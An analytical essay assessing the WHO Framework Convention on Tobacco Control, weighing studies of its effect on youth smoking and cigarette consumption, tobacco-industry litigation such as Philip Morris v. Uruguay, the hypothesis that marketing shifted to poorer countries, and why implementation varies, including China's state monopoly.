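*Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention* (Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct attempt to measure the treaty's effect. It uses an interrupted time series, which extends the trend from before ratification to estimate what would have happened without the treaty (the counterfactual), then compares that estimate with what did happen. Because countries ratified in different years, the study counts each country's year of ratification as year zero and includes ten years on either side. It covers 171 countries but analyses China separately.

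The analysis focuses on smokers aged 10 to 24, since most lifelong smokers start by 25 and young people respond more to price. Ten years after ratification, the 170 countries other than China had 24 million fewer young smokers than the earlier trend implied, a reduction of 15.5 percent. These countries also had 2 million more people aged 45 to 59 who had quit. In 23 countries, taxes rose by at least ten percentage points as a share of the retail price between 2008 and 2012. Youth smoking there fell about three times as fast, relative to the earlier trend, as in countries with smaller tax changes.

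The result for young smokers is uncertain. The confidence interval runs from 0.4 million to 47.6 million, so the data are compatible with almost no effect. The study also had no comparison group of countries that stayed out of the treaty, so other changes around the time of ratification, such as in incomes or cigarette prices, could be mistaken for an effect of the treaty. The data came from another modelled series, the Global Burden of Disease study, which fills gaps between surveys with estimates. Paraje and colleagues acknowledge that this smoothing can affect their results, but they found similar results using only countries with more surveys.

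The breakdown by income raises a further doubt. The largest estimated effect was in low-income countries, where youth prevalence ended up about 37 percent below the projected trend. Yet actual prevalence there barely changed, from about 8.7 percent before ratification to 8.2 percent after. The estimate therefore assumes that youth smoking would have climbed to well over 10 percent without the treaty. That is possible, given how many companies were looking for customers in such countries, but the projection extends a curve fitted to ten years of data for another ten. In high-income countries, the decline in youth prevalence slowed after ratification. In China, which also ratified the treaty, youth prevalence rose from 10.7 to 13.1 percent.

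The worldwide projection is easier to believe because it implies about 155 million young smokers without the treaty, close to the 153 million at ratification. But Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019) used a similar method in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control on global cigarette consumption* and found no significant change in the rate of decline in global consumption after 2003. The study by Paraje and colleagues makes a worldwide effect plausible but doesn't show how large it was.

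### How governments used the treaty

Another way to look for an effect is to ask the people who wrote the laws. In 2014 the Conference of the Parties commissioned a group of seven outside experts to assess the convention's first decade. Members visited twelve countries, three from each income level, and interviewed 350 officials, campaigners, researchers and others. *Impact assessment of the WHO FCTC over its first decade* (Fong, Chung-Hall and Craig, 2018) explains that the interviewers asked whether each measure would have passed without the treaty and, if so, whether it would have passed as quickly or been as strong.

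The clearest examples are tobacco laws that had stalled before countries joined the convention. *Impact of the WHO FCTC on tobacco control* (Craig, Fong and colleagues, 2019) reports that Iran's government had failed three times to introduce a comprehensive law before it joined in 2005, then passed one in 2006. Sri Lanka, where the industry had helped block a 1999 draft, also passed a law in 2006, the year after it joined. Kenya, Bangladesh and Madagascar had no national tobacco law before they joined.

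Governments also copied each other. At a 1999 meeting in Geneva on the future treaty, Canada presented the large pictorial warnings it was about to introduce. Brazil's delegation took the idea home, and in 2002 Brazil became the second country to require such warnings. Later, British officials used definitions from the treaty's guidelines when they wrote rules for plain packaging.

The treaty gave health ministries a reason to involve more powerful departments. In Brazil it led to a permanent commission that now includes 18 ministries. In the Philippines it supplied the finance department with health arguments for a large tax increase. British officials said that being able to cite an international commitment made it easier to win support from several parties on tobacco than on alcohol, which has no such treaty. Campaigners could use the same commitment against a government that was slow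 to act. In Bangladesh, they called for a national law while the treaty was still under negotiation, and parliament passed one in 2005.

These accounts have an obvious bias. The countries volunteered, and the experts chose ones that already had some tobacco policies. Each country's contact officials for the convention picked the people to interview, and 217 of the 350 worked for governments. People who have spent years on a treaty have reason to credit it. Puska and Daube (2018), the group's chair and vice-chair, accept in *Impact assessment of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* that much progress would have come without the convention, but they still consider the interviews the strongest evidence of its influence.

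That seems right for the laws, at least in Iran and Sri Lanka, where the timing fits and earlier attempts had failed. The interviews cannot show how much less people smoked as a result. In 2013, Turkey became the first country to reach WHO's highest standard on all its main measures, but interviewees there reported that cigarette consumption had been rising since 2012.

### The treaty in court

Companies have often sued to stop tobacco laws, and governments have used the convention in their defence. *The impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Zhou, Liberman and Ricafort, 2018) collected 96 court decisions on such challenges from 26 jurisdictions. Judges cited the convention in 45 of the decisions and upheld the government's measure in full in 80 percent of those, compared with 67 percent of the decisions that did not cite it. The researchers put little weight on this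 gap. Judges who have decided to uphold a law may be more inclined to cite a treaty that supports it, and the decisions came from databases that contain only the cases their editors selected.

The judges' reasoning is better evidence. In Sri Lanka, a company argued that a power to require "health warnings" did not cover pictures. The court of appeal disagreed, reading the law in light of the convention and its guidelines. Kenya's constitution makes treaties part of national law, and judges there used the convention to uphold a charge on tobacco companies that funds tobacco control.

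The best-known case began in 2010, when Philip Morris International, through two Swiss subsidiaries and a Uruguayan one, took Uruguay to arbitration under the country's investment treaty with Switzerland. According to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2016), the company objected to two rules. One required warnings over 80 percent of the front and back of each pack, and the other limited each brand to a single variant so that companies could not suggest that some versions were safer. The company wanted Uruguay to repeal both rules and pay about $25 million. In July 2016 the arbitrators dismissed every claim and, as IISD's *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* reports, ordered the company to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's legal costs.

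According to Zhou and colleagues, the convention helped Uruguay in two ways. The arbitrators accepted that Uruguay's rules had a genuine health purpose partly because they implemented the convention. They also held that Uruguay could rely on the international evidence behind the convention without carrying out its own studies. That is valuable to a small country facing a company with a large research budget. NCD Alliance's *Uruguay's cigarette labelling victory also a win for the FCTC* (2016) notes that the arbitrators gave the convention this weight even though Switzerland was not a party to it. Uruguay might still have won without the convention, since governments usually win such cases. But the convention's minimum size for warnings is only 30 percent of the pack, so here it protected a government that had gone much further.

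By contrast, arbitrators refused in December 2015 to hear Philip Morris's claim against Australia. The Australian government had announced in April 2010 that it would require plain packs, without logos or brand colours. In February 2011 Philip Morris transferred ownership of its Australian business to a Hong Kong subsidiary, Philip Morris Asia, which then sued under an investment treaty between Hong Kong and Australia. The arbitrators found that the company had restructured mainly to gain the treaty's protection, when it could already foresee the dispute, and that this was an abuse of rights.

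Supporters often cite the Uruguayan and Australian cases together, but only the Uruguayan one is very informative about the convention. *Highlights and Implications of ICSID Tribunal Arbitral Award Against Subsidiaries of PMI* (2016), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the Australian decision was about jurisdiction, while the Uruguayan one dealt with the substance. The Australian case is more useful as an example of relocation. Philip Morris moved only ownership, not factories or sales, to challenge a law in a country where it was still selling cigarettes. The convention doesn't prevent this, and a company can still do it if it arranges its ownership early enough.

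## The case that the convention let the harm shift to poorer countries

The main evidence comes from *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, published by Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and three colleagues in the BMJ, a medical journal, in June 2019. They found no sign that the treaty had sped up the worldwide decline in cigarette consumption. After 2003, rich countries consumed fewer cigarettes than their model forecast, and poorer countries consumed more. They suggested that strict rules in rich countries had led tobacco companies to move their marketing and lobbying to countries with weaker rules. If so, the convention encouraged some of the relocation that its supporters hoped it would prevent. But the study did not test this explanation, and the evidence for it is much weaker than for the global result.

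### Cigarettes per adult

The study measures consumption per adult, which is the number of cigarettes consumed in a year per person aged 15 or over, including non-smokers. "Consumption" means legal sales, or production plus imports minus exports where that figure was more reliable. The data come from a companion paper, *Cigarette consumption estimates for 71 countries from 1970 to 2015*, for which Hoffman, Mammone and colleagues (2019) sought national figures in 214 countries and found usable ones for 71. Those 71 countries consume over 95 percent of the world's cigarettes and have 85 percent of its people, though only seven are in Africa.

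Sales records preserve sudden changes that are smoothed out in the modelled survey data behind most prevalence estimates. In one widely used modelled series, Russian consumption rises gently from 1993 to 2012. The yearly sales records show it more than doubling between 1996 and 2002 and then levelling off. This difference matters when studying a treaty adopted in 2003, because the sales records place the rise before adoption, while the modelled series spreads it across the years before and after.

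The records also leave out smuggled cigarettes, loose and chewing tobacco, and products such as bidis, the cheap hand-rolled cigarettes common in India. If someone switches from bidis to factory cigarettes, or from smuggled packs to legal ones, recorded consumption rises even if they smoke no more.

### Two estimates of a world without the treaty

The researchers needed a counterfactual, and they built it in two ways.

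One was an interrupted time series, applied to yearly changes instead of totals. If consumption per adult goes from 1,500 cigarettes to 1,490 and then to 1,475, the yearly changes are −10 and −15. The researchers fitted a straight line to the yearly changes up to 2003, extended it, and checked whether the later changes jumped to a new level or followed a different slope. A decline that continued on its earlier trend would therefore not count as an effect. If the treaty worked, the later changes should have fallen below the line, for example to −30 where the line gave −15.

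The other method was a forecast. Using data from before the treaty, the researchers estimated how a country's cigarette consumption varied with its economy, political system, tobacco industry and level of human development. They then put each country's later figures for those factors into the same equation to forecast its consumption. For example, if an extra $1,000 of income per person went with 20 more cigarettes per adult before 2003, a country whose income per person then grew by $5,000 would have a forecast 100 cigarettes per adult higher, other things being equal. The gap between forecast and actual consumption is the estimated effect of the treaty.

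Each forecast has a prediction interval, the range that should contain the actual figure 95 percent of the time if the old relationships still hold. A figure outside the interval suggests that something changed but does not show what.

### What happened after 2003

The table gives the BMJ study's main results. In the middle column, a positive number means consumption fell more slowly, or rose faster, than it would have on the earlier trend.

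| Countries | Shift in the yearly change after 2003, in cigarettes per adult (95% confidence interval) | Actual consumption per adult compared with the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| World | +24 (−1 to +49) | 150 more in 2008, inside the interval |
| High-income | −23 (−67 to +22) | Over 1,000 fewer in 2013, outside the interval by 2007 |
| Low- and middle-income | +32 (+2 to +62) | Over 500 more in 2013, outside the interval by 2010 |

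Both global estimates are unfavorable to the treaty, but neither is statistically significant. The 2008 gap was 150 cigarettes and would have had to reach 364 to fall outside the 95 percent interval. The data are therefore compatible with the treaty having had no effect, a modest benefit, or some harm.

The global result held in 42 additional analyses, none of which showed a faster global decline. The researchers moved the starting date to 1999, when work on the treaty began, and then to the year the treaty became binding in each country. They removed China, as well as countries that had broken up since 1970, such as the Soviet Union. They also allowed for delays of one and two years, and ran the forecast without weighting countries by population.

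The forecast method gave a similar split by region. European consumption was far below the forecast and Asian consumption was well above it. Consumption in the Americas stayed close to its existing downward trend, although the United States and Canada did better than the rest of the region. African consumption also appeared to be above the forecast, but the data were poor.

The figure of 500 is the gap between actual consumption and the forecast, not the change since 2003. It is easy to misread, and York University's press release for the study, *Global tobacco control treaty is leaving some countries vulnerable* (2019), described it as an increase of more than 500 cigarettes per adult. Consumption in these countries had been falling slightly before the treaty, so part of the gap is a further decline that the model forecast but that did not happen.

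### How solid the split is

The result for high-income countries is the weaker of the two. The yearly-change method found no significant acceleration there, so the shortfall of over 1,000 cigarettes rests on the forecast alone, and the forecast looks too high. In Hoffman and colleagues' data, the nine high-income countries among the world's twenty largest consumers averaged about 1,450 cigarettes per adult in 2010. If the figure for 2013 was similar, the model must have forecast around 2,400. *Associations between cigarette prices and consumption in Europe 2004–2014* (Laverty, Millett and Filippidis, 2020) used the same dataset and found that consumption in 23 European countries fell by 29.5 cigarettes per adult a year, or about 300 over the decade. The comparison is rough because the two groups of countries differ, but it suggests that most of the 1,000 is forecast growth that did not occur,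 in countries where smoking had been declining since the 1980s.

Europe is the only region where the yearly-change method found a faster decline. Russia may account for some of it. *Tobacco control* (Bauld, 2019), an editorial published with the study, also notes that Russian consumption boomed in the years before 2003. The end of that boom would have pulled the European trend downwards around 2003, but Russia did not join the convention until 2008.

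The result for low- and middle-income countries is stronger because the two methods give similar estimates. An extra 32 cigarettes a year adds up to about 320 over ten years, compared with 500 from the forecast method. But the increase was concentrated in upper-middle-income countries, where the shift was +45 (7 to 83). Lower-middle-income countries showed no clear change (+10, −11 to +31), and the sample included only five low-income countries. If companies had moved to the countries with the weakest governments, the increase should not have been concentrated in the upper-middle-income group.

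Paraje and colleagues, who estimated that the treaty had reduced the number of young smokers, dispute the global result. They object to 2003 as the starting date because only five countries ratified the treaty that year. This objection has limited force, since the BMJ study repeated its analysis using each country's own date. Their objection to using data back to 1970 to establish the trend is stronger. The published coefficients imply a trend line that runs from a yearly rise of about 22 cigarettes per adult in the early 1970s to a yearly fall of about 31 by 2003. Extended to 2013, the line gives a yearly fall of about 48. The decline probably would not have kept getting steeper at that rate, and a treaty that kept it steady would look like a failure when measured against this line. However, the forecast method does not depend on the line, and it also showed no faster global decline.

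Their third objection is that the number of young smokers is a better measure than cigarettes per adult. That measure is reasonable for predicting future deaths, but it does not make the sales data wrong. Both studies could be right if fewer young people started smoking while existing smokers smoked more. The BMJ study rejects the kind of smoothed data that Paraje and colleagues use.

A regression in *FCTC ratification, smoking prevalence, and GDP per capita* also appears to favour the treaty, with male smoking prevalence 0.36 percentage points lower for each year since a country ratified. But the estimate may simply reflect the general decline in smoking over time, because the number of years since ratification goes up with each calendar year.

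The short period covered limits all of these findings. Countries bound by the treaty from 2005 had until 2010 to ban advertising, and the forecasts stop three years later, at 2013. The BMJ study acknowledges that ten years may have been too short. It is good evidence that adopting the treaty did not quickly change the trend in world consumption, but weaker evidence about the treaty's longer-term effect.

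### Fewer smokers, more cigarettes

WHO's figures show prevalence falling in every income group, even though consumption in poorer countries was above forecast. The two measures can move in opposite directions because consumption per adult depends on both how many people smoke and how much each of them smokes.

In a hypothetical town of 100 adults, 30 smoke an average of 8 cigarettes a day, so the town consumes 240 a day, or 2.4 per adult. Ten years later only 25 smoke, but they average 12 a day, so the town consumes 300 a day, or 3 per adult. Smoking prevalence has fallen from 30 to 25 percent, while consumption per adult has risen by a quarter.

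A health ministry would be right to call the fall in prevalence progress, because quitting protects health more than cutting down does. A cigarette company could still see the same town as a growing market. Consumption is arguably more relevant than prevalence to the question of relocation, because companies earn money from the number of cigarettes they sell, not the number of people who buy them.

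The two measures can also diverge for more mundane reasons. WHO counts chewing tobacco and other products that the sales data exclude, so a move from those products to cigarettes raises measured consumption without raising prevalence. People also understate their smoking in surveys.

### The relocation explanation

The BMJ study's proposed mechanism has three steps. Rich countries raise taxes and ban advertising, which makes marketing there less profitable. Companies then put more of their marketing and lobbying into poorer countries with weaker rules. The marketing attracts new smokers and the lobbying delays new laws, so people there smoke more than they otherwise would.

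The study has data on the outcome but does not test the middle step, whether companies shifted their lobbying and marketing. Hoffman was careful about this in the York University press release, where he said the numbers "could support" the idea and prefaced the possibility of harm with "If this is true". Six years later, the researchers' own institute, Global Strategy Lab, was less cautious. Its report *Where to next?* (2025) states that stricter rules gave companies an incentive to make this shift, but offers no new evidence that they did. It also describes consumption in high-income countries as continuing its historical decline, which fits the yearly-change results better than it fits the forecast.

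The middle step is also less economically obvious than it sounds. A company will pay for a billboard in Jakarta if it brings in more than it costs, whatever the law in Berlin. A German ban causes extra advertising in Indonesia only if something was holding the company back before, such as a fixed marketing budget or a shortage of managers. Some firms probably work under such limits. But a company could advertise heavily in poorer countries because it is legal and profitable there, without having moved any advertising from richer ones.

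There is plenty of evidence that tobacco is heavily advertised in poorer countries. Savell, Gilmore and colleagues (2015), in *The environmental profile of a community's health*, sent investigators on one-kilometre walks through 462 communities in 16 countries between 2009 and 2012. They counted an average of 2.8 tobacco advertisements per walk in low-income countries and 0.2 in high-income ones. After statistical adjustment, the count was 81 times higher in low-income countries, but the exact multiple is very uncertain because the confidence interval runs from 4 to 1,578. Of the 95 low-income communities, 88 were in India, which had joined the convention in 2004, so most of the advertisements counted in low-income countries were in a country the treaty already covered.

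The walks recorded a difference between places at one time, so they cannot show that advertising moved. The same gap would appear if rich countries had taken down their posters and nothing had changed elsewhere.

One Philip Morris International campaign comes closer to showing that restrictions in one country lead to more marketing in others. *Big Tobacco, Alcohol, and Food and NCDs in LMICs*, a commentary on industry marketing, describes how the company faced a legal challenge in Germany in 2011 over advertising said to encourage young people to smoke, but continued rolling out the campaign in more than 50 countries. It put up huge billboards in Indonesia, where advertising law was weak, and posters in Brazilian shops, where inspectors did little to enforce a ban. The company took advantage of differences between countries' rules. But it already intended the campaign for many markets, so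 the case does not show that the German challenge led to more advertising in Indonesia or Brazil.

Consumption figures give the relocation explanation only limited support. Hoffman and colleagues report that annual consumption rose by about 100 billion cigarettes in Indonesia and by 750 billion in China over the decade to 2013. Indonesia is a plausible case of relocation because it is a large market outside the treaty and has weak advertising rules. The much larger increase in China is weak evidence for relocation because state-owned companies dominate that market.

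More recent sales are evidence against a continuing shift. In the 99 countries covered by the supplement to *Identifying Effective Tax Policies to Reduce Cigarette Smoking*, total sales fell between 2014 and 2024 from 1.49 to 0.97 trillion cigarettes in high-income countries and from 4.07 to 3.85 trillion in low- and middle-income ones. The poorer group's share of the total rose from 73 to 80 percent even though it bought fewer cigarettes. *The FCTC Turns 10* notes that companies draw a growing share of their wealth from poorer markets. This common argument calls for caution, since that share can grow merely because rich markets are shrinking.

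Companies had also been expanding into poorer countries since the 1960s, so even if relocation raised consumption after 2003, the treaty would be responsible only for what it added to that expansion.

### Incomes, China and European rules

Rising incomes are the most obvious alternative explanation, and the BMJ study itself mentions them. If wages grow faster than cigarette prices, smokers can afford more cigarettes even if no company changes its behaviour.

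*The association between cigarette affordability and consumption* (He, Shang and Chaloupka, 2018) measured affordability as the share of a country's income per person needed to buy 100 packs of its cheapest cigarettes. Between 2001 and 2014, the share fell by 33 percent in lower-middle-income countries, a group that then included China. It rose by 63 percent in high-income countries and more than doubled in upper-middle-income ones. Cigarettes therefore became more affordable in some poorer countries and less affordable in rich ones, which is consistent with the split in consumption.

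The size of the effect is uncertain. He and colleagues estimate that consumption falls by 2 percent when the share rises by 10 percent. At that rate, a 33 percent fall in the share would raise consumption by about 8 percent. An earlier study they cite found a response more than twice as strong, which would imply an increase of over 20 percent. For a country consuming 1,300 cigarettes per adult, about the average in their data, the increase would be between about 100 and 300 cigarettes a year. Affordability could therefore explain a good part of the 500-cigarette gap, but probably not all.

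Two details suggest that affordability is not the full explanation. The BMJ study's forecast already included variables for each country's economy, so ordinary income growth should not have produced a gap unless smokers responded to it differently after 2003. In low-income countries, the cost of cigarettes relative to income barely changed, yet He and colleagues found that consumption per adult rose by 17 percent. Something else probably contributed to that increase, and marketing is a reasonable candidate.

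China's size makes the averages hard to interpret. Eleven of the twenty largest cigarette-consuming countries in 2010 were low- or middle-income, counting Russia. China had 40 percent of the adults in those eleven countries and consumed 64 percent of the cigarettes. The yearly-change method gave a shift of +63 cigarettes for China, about twice the figure for low- and middle-income countries as a group. Removing China left the global result unchanged, but the main text of the BMJ study does not give the low- and middle-income result without China, which would be the most useful figure here. A study by He and colleagues, whose averages appear to count every country equally, found that consumption per adult fell by 16 percent in lower-middle-income countries and by 33 percent in upper-middle-income ones. The rise in poorer countries may therefore be largely a rise in China and a few other places.

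The BMJ study links Europe's decline to the European Union, which requires new members to adopt strict tobacco rules. Ten countries joined in May 2004, a year after WHO's members adopted the convention, so it would be easy to mistake an effect of EU membership for an effect of the treaty. But EU membership cannot fully explain the decline. *Beyond MPOWER*, a review of European smoking rates, observes that countries have followed different paths despite sharing features such as EU accession. EU rules also don't explain the Asian figures.

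### A treaty that worked less well in poorer countries

The split could also have arisen without companies moving anything, because governments in poorer countries did less to implement the treaty. Most of the published reactions to the study offered roughly this explanation.

Forrest, Taylor and Dossoumon (2019) replied in *Why Governments Must Prioritise Sustained Tobacco Control Investment* on behalf of the Framework Convention Alliance, a coalition of groups that support the treaty. They accepted the result but argued that the convention was never a "magic bullet". Low- and middle-income countries were spending at most one US cent per person on tobacco control, against an estimated need of 11 cents. On this view, the study measured the effect of signing the treaty, not of carrying it out. The distinction is fair, but it is also a problem with the treaty that many members cannot afford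 to carry it out.

In a letter to the BMJ, *Do more to end smoking among the 1.3 billion tobacco users* (2019), Yach, Latif and Yurekli agreed with the study's overall conclusions but faulted it for neglecting the long-term value of treaties and the needs of existing smokers. They argued that the convention's measures came mainly from the experience of rich countries and did not always suit others. In India, for instance, shops sell cigarettes singly, so many smokers never see the warning on the pack. They called for more help with quitting and for "harm reduction", which usually means moving smokers to less dangerous nicotine products. All three worked for a foundation that received $80 million from Philip Morris International in both 2018 and 2019. The Indian example is sound regardless, but this funding is a reason for more scepticism about their preferred remedy.

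This explanation and relocation can both be true, since weak enforcement would make a country attractive to a company. A stricter rule in a rich country makes matters worse in a poorer one if companies relocate in response, but has no effect there if weak enforcement is the only problem.

### Data that could separate the explanations

The most useful evidence would be each company's spending on marketing and lobbying by country and year. If companies are relocating in response to regulation, their spending in poorer countries should jump soon after a large rich market tightens its rules, and by more than local income growth would explain. Spending should instead track local incomes, regardless of what happens abroad, if affordability is the cause. Companies have these figures but rarely publish them. The convention requires only some companies to disclose them, and only to governments, which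 may keep them private.

Data on sales by brand would be nearly as good. Marketing by international companies should mainly raise sales of their own brands, while greater affordability should raise sales of local brands as well. Local rivals may copy the international companies' methods, however, as the Korean monopoly did in the 1980s. Researchers could also compare countries where incomes and cigarette prices moved alike but advertising laws differed. If sales grew faster where advertising stayed legal, that would be evidence that marketing contributed. If the difference widened after each new restriction in a rich country, that would be evidence of relocation.

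Another check is to look at markets that foreign companies can hardly enter, where relocation should have little effect. China is the obvious example, and its large increase gives some support to affordability as the explanation. But China is only one country, and its state-owned companies had their own reasons to sell more.

Some better data are coming but are not yet published. Global Strategy Lab's *Advancing Tobacco Control Through Gender Data* describes survey estimates of how many cigarettes men and women smoke per day in 172 countries, and a new analysis of the treaty's effect on consumption by each sex. These should show whether poorer countries have more smokers or heavier ones, but not where companies spend their money. Hoffman and colleagues found that existing government reports were often of poor quality and hard to compare, and proposed that the treaty's parties be legally required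 to publish yearly figures on tobacco production, trade and sales.

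## Why the convention is carried out so unevenly

The convention can fall short in a country because the country never joined, because it joined without passing the laws the convention requires, or because it passed them but did little to enforce them. These gaps have different causes, and money or legal pressure would help with some more than others.

### Countries outside the treaty

Only about a dozen WHO member states are still outside the convention. WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Parties* counts 183 parties, including the European Union, with more than 90 percent of the world's population. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* gives the same total for March 2026. Malawi, a tobacco exporter, was the latest to join and has been bound by the convention since August 2023.

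The United States and Switzerland signed the convention but never ratified it, and Indonesia did neither, according to the news organisation The Examination. Argentina signed in September 2003 but has not ratified, according to the treaty's list of ratifications. The convention closed for signature in June 2004, so Indonesia would now have to accede, a single step with the same effect as ratification. Any member of the United Nations can join, so the US decision in January 2025 to leave WHO does not prevent it from joining.

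Membership in the convention is a poor guide to what a country does about tobacco. Opposition from tobacco-growing provinces blocked ratification in Argentina, but the country still passed a fairly strong national tobacco law in 2011. The Swiss government has said that it wants to join but must first tighten its advertising rules. Other governments joined with laws at least as weak as Switzerland's and promised to improve them later.

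### Laws that parties have not passed

In its tenth report on the global tobacco epidemic, WHO (2025) tracks six groups of measures under the acronym MPOWER: monitoring tobacco use, protecting people from smoke, offering help to quit, warning of the dangers, enforcing advertising bans and raising taxes. WHO sets a "best-practice" level for each group, but a country can miss that level and still comply with the treaty.

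The figures below come from *Tobacco control efforts protect 6.1 billion people* (2025), WHO's own summary of the report, published by its office for the Americas, PAHO.

| Measure | What the convention requires | Coverage in the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Pictorial warnings | Warnings are compulsory, pictures optional | 110 countries, 62% of people |
| Smoke-free places | Protection indoors, with no deadline | 79 countries, about 33% of people |
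| Advertising bans | A full ban within five years, if the constitution allows | 68 countries, over 25% of people |
| Media campaigns | Promotion of public awareness | 36% of people |
| Help with quitting | Promotion of quitting, with no duty to pay for it | 33% of people have access to cost-covered services |
| Taxes | No minimum rate | 3 countries have reached best practice since 2022 |

Altogether, 155 countries have at least one measure at the best-practice level, and 40 have none. Brazil, Mauritius, the Netherlands and Türkiye have every measure at that level, and seven more countries are one measure short.

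Some of the gaps are plain breaches of the treaty. More than 30 countries still let companies sell cigarettes without a compulsory health warning. Only about a dozen countries are outside the treaty, so at least 18 or so of the countries without warnings must be parties, and the three-year deadline for requiring warnings passed long ago for nearly all of them.

Governments' own reports are more favorable than WHO's figures. In the WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Global progress in implementation of the WHO FCTC* (2025), 90 percent of reporting parties said they had a comprehensive set of tobacco laws. Both sets of figures can be correct, because each government decides what counts as comprehensive and 54 parties sent no report. More than a quarter of reporting parties also described new measures stricter than the treaty requires, and the Maldives has banned sales to anyone born in 2007 or later.

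### Laws without enforcement

Much less is known about enforcement, because it is easier to count laws than to check whether bars and shops obey them. WHO cautions that the rules on warnings are enforced inconsistently. When the WHO FCTC Secretariat asked parties for their priorities, 103 answered and 18 named the enforcement of existing laws. More than 18 probably have a problem with enforcement, since governments have little reason to volunteer that people ignore their laws.

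The advertisements that Savell and colleagues counted in Indian communities are more direct evidence, because India had a national advertising law at the time. But that law made an exception for shops, so some of the advertisements may have been legal and may reflect a weak law rather than weak enforcement.

### Money and staff

Of the 129 parties that reported in 2025, 88 said they lacked staff and 87 said they lacked money. Sixty-six named interference by the tobacco industry, and 33 called it their main barrier. These are governments' own explanations, and a government can more easily admit to lacking money than to lacking political will. But the reported lack of money is consistent with the Framework Convention Alliance's estimate that poorer countries were spending far less on tobacco control than they needed.

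Governments get limited outside help in carrying out the convention. Specialist centres that advise them assisted 95 parties in 2024, slightly fewer than in the previous reporting period. No dedicated cooperation projects between developing countries have run since 2020, although the secretariat still puts governments in touch with each other.

Lack of money is a good explanation for the neglect of measures that need funding, such as clinics, inspectors and television campaigns. 110 countries have run no anti-tobacco campaign since 2022. But it does not explain low taxes well, because a higher cigarette tax usually brings in more revenue, and 134 countries have still failed to make cigarettes less affordable. Three parties told the secretariat that they had cut taxes on a tobacco product: Georgia on snuff, New Zealand on heated tobacco and Sweden on snus, a moist oral tobacco. Lack of administrative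 capacity does not explain the cuts in at least New Zealand and Sweden.

Poor countries can pass strong laws too. Ethiopia, one of the world's poorest countries, is one measure short of the full set of measures, as are Ireland, Spain and New Zealand. Poverty probably has more effect on how well a law is carried out than on whether it passes.

### Wording and the absence of penalties

The convention's qualified wording explains some of the pattern. Nearly all reporting parties (125) ban sales to minors, which the treaty clearly requires. Only nine reported any progress on liability, where the duty is so vague that a government can do nothing and still say it has complied.

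But pictorial warnings are a serious counterexample. They are optional, yet they have spread from 9 countries in 2007 to 110. The advertising ban is compulsory and has a deadline, but only 68 countries have reached the best-practice level. The exception for parties whose constitutions prevent a full ban explains only a minority of the rest. In 2025, 26 parties said they were in this position, and 21 of those said they restricted all forms of advertising instead, but more than 120 countries lack a best-practice ban.

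Cost and opposition seem to affect which measures countries carry out at least as much as the treaty's wording does. Manufacturers print the health warnings at their own expense, and a health ministry can copy the design from a neighbouring country. An advertising ban takes income from broadcasters, publishers and sports clubs, which may then lobby alongside the tobacco companies.

The reporting rule is a better test of what happens when a treaty has no penalties, because reporting is a clear duty, requires no new law and offends no powerful industry. Even so, almost a third of parties missed the 2025 round. The secretariat's new questionnaire and online system might have discouraged some governments, but almost as many parties reported on time as in earlier rounds. A small government may lack someone to fill in the form, but that does not explain why China also failed to report.

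### Farmers and finance ministries

Among the reporting parties, 57 percent grow tobacco and 58 percent manufacture tobacco products. Only 12 percent of the tobacco-growing parties, or about nine countries, have programmes to help farmers switch to something else. The tobacco industry's share of worldwide manufacturing value added fell from 1.8 percent in 2002 to 0.8 percent in 2022, but districts where most families sell leaf to a single buyer still depend on it.

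Farm interests do not always prevent strong laws, though. Brazil is the world's largest exporter of tobacco leaf, yet it has all of WHO's measures in place. Its growers sell mostly abroad, so a smoking ban in São Paulo costs them very little. The conflict is sharper where a government depends on domestic cigarette sales, and sharper still where it owns the cigarette company.

### China's state monopoly

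China ratified the convention in 2005. Its state-owned company, China National Tobacco Corporation, makes and sells nearly half the world's cigarettes, most of them to Chinese smokers. The regulator, the State Tobacco Monopoly Administration, is in practice the same organisation, with shared leaders and local offices. The regulator sets production quotas, licenses shops and controls prices, and the company collects the profit. Officials who cut the quota to protect health would also cut their own organisation's income.

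In 2023 the taxes and profits of China's tobacco industry came to about 1.5 trillion yuan, and its payments to the state were roughly 7 percent of government revenue. Tobacco-growing provinces such as Yunnan depend on the industry much more heavily. The state tobacco monopoly also has a seat on the group of ministries that coordinates China's work under the convention. The industry ministry, which oversees the monopoly, led that group until 2018, when the national health commission took over.

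Two tax increases show how this arrangement can weaken a health policy. In 2009 the government raised cigarette taxes on producers, but the monopoly paid the tax out of its profits and left shop prices almost unchanged. This moved money from one part of the state to another and gave smokers no new reason to quit. In 2015 the government raised the tax on wholesalers, and this time the monopoly raised its prices too. Cigarette sales fell that year and again in 2016. A state monopoly can therefore also be a powerful tool for tobacco control, since one decision in Beijing changes prices across the country, but the government has rarely used it that way.

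China has moved slowly on other measures. Beijing banned smoking in indoor public places in 2015, and other large cities have similar rules. The central government published a draft national ban in 2014 but did not adopt it, and The Examination lists the lack of a national ban as a failure to carry out a core part of the treaty. Chinese packs carry text warnings over 35 percent of their main faces, with no pictures. That is far below what Brazil or Türkiye requires, but it meets the convention's minimum.

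China's tobacco monopoly helps make tobacco policy, as both owner and regulator, and few people inside government have the power to overrule it. State ownership alone does not explain China's record. Thailand also has a state cigarette company, yet it banned tobacco advertising early and later became the first Asian country to require plain packs. Its health ministry could push for those laws from outside the tobacco business.

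### Brazil and Türkiye compared with China and Indonesia

The smoking rates in this table come from national household surveys. The Brazilian figures cover people aged 18 and over and the others cover people aged 15 and over, so changes within a country are more reliable than gaps between countries.

| Country | Ratified | Main steps | Share of adults who smoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 2005 | Pictorial warnings in 2002; national smoking ban passed in 2011 and in force from 2014 | 34.8% (1989), 12.6% (2019) |
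| Türkiye | 2004 | Smoking ban passed in 2008 and extended to bars and restaurants in 2009; plain packs by 2020 | 31.2% (2008), 27.1% (2012), 31.6% (2016) |
| China | 2005 | City smoking bans; text warnings; effective tax increase in 2015 | 28.1% (2010), 26.6% (2018), 23.2% (2024) |
| Indonesia | No | Pictorial warnings in 2014; stricter national rules in 2024 | 36.1% (2011), 34.5% (2021), all tobacco use |

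Brazil is the clearest success, but only part of that success is due to the convention. By 2008, three years after ratification, smoking had already fallen to about 17 percent, but Brazil had restricted advertising and put picture warnings on packs before the convention existed.

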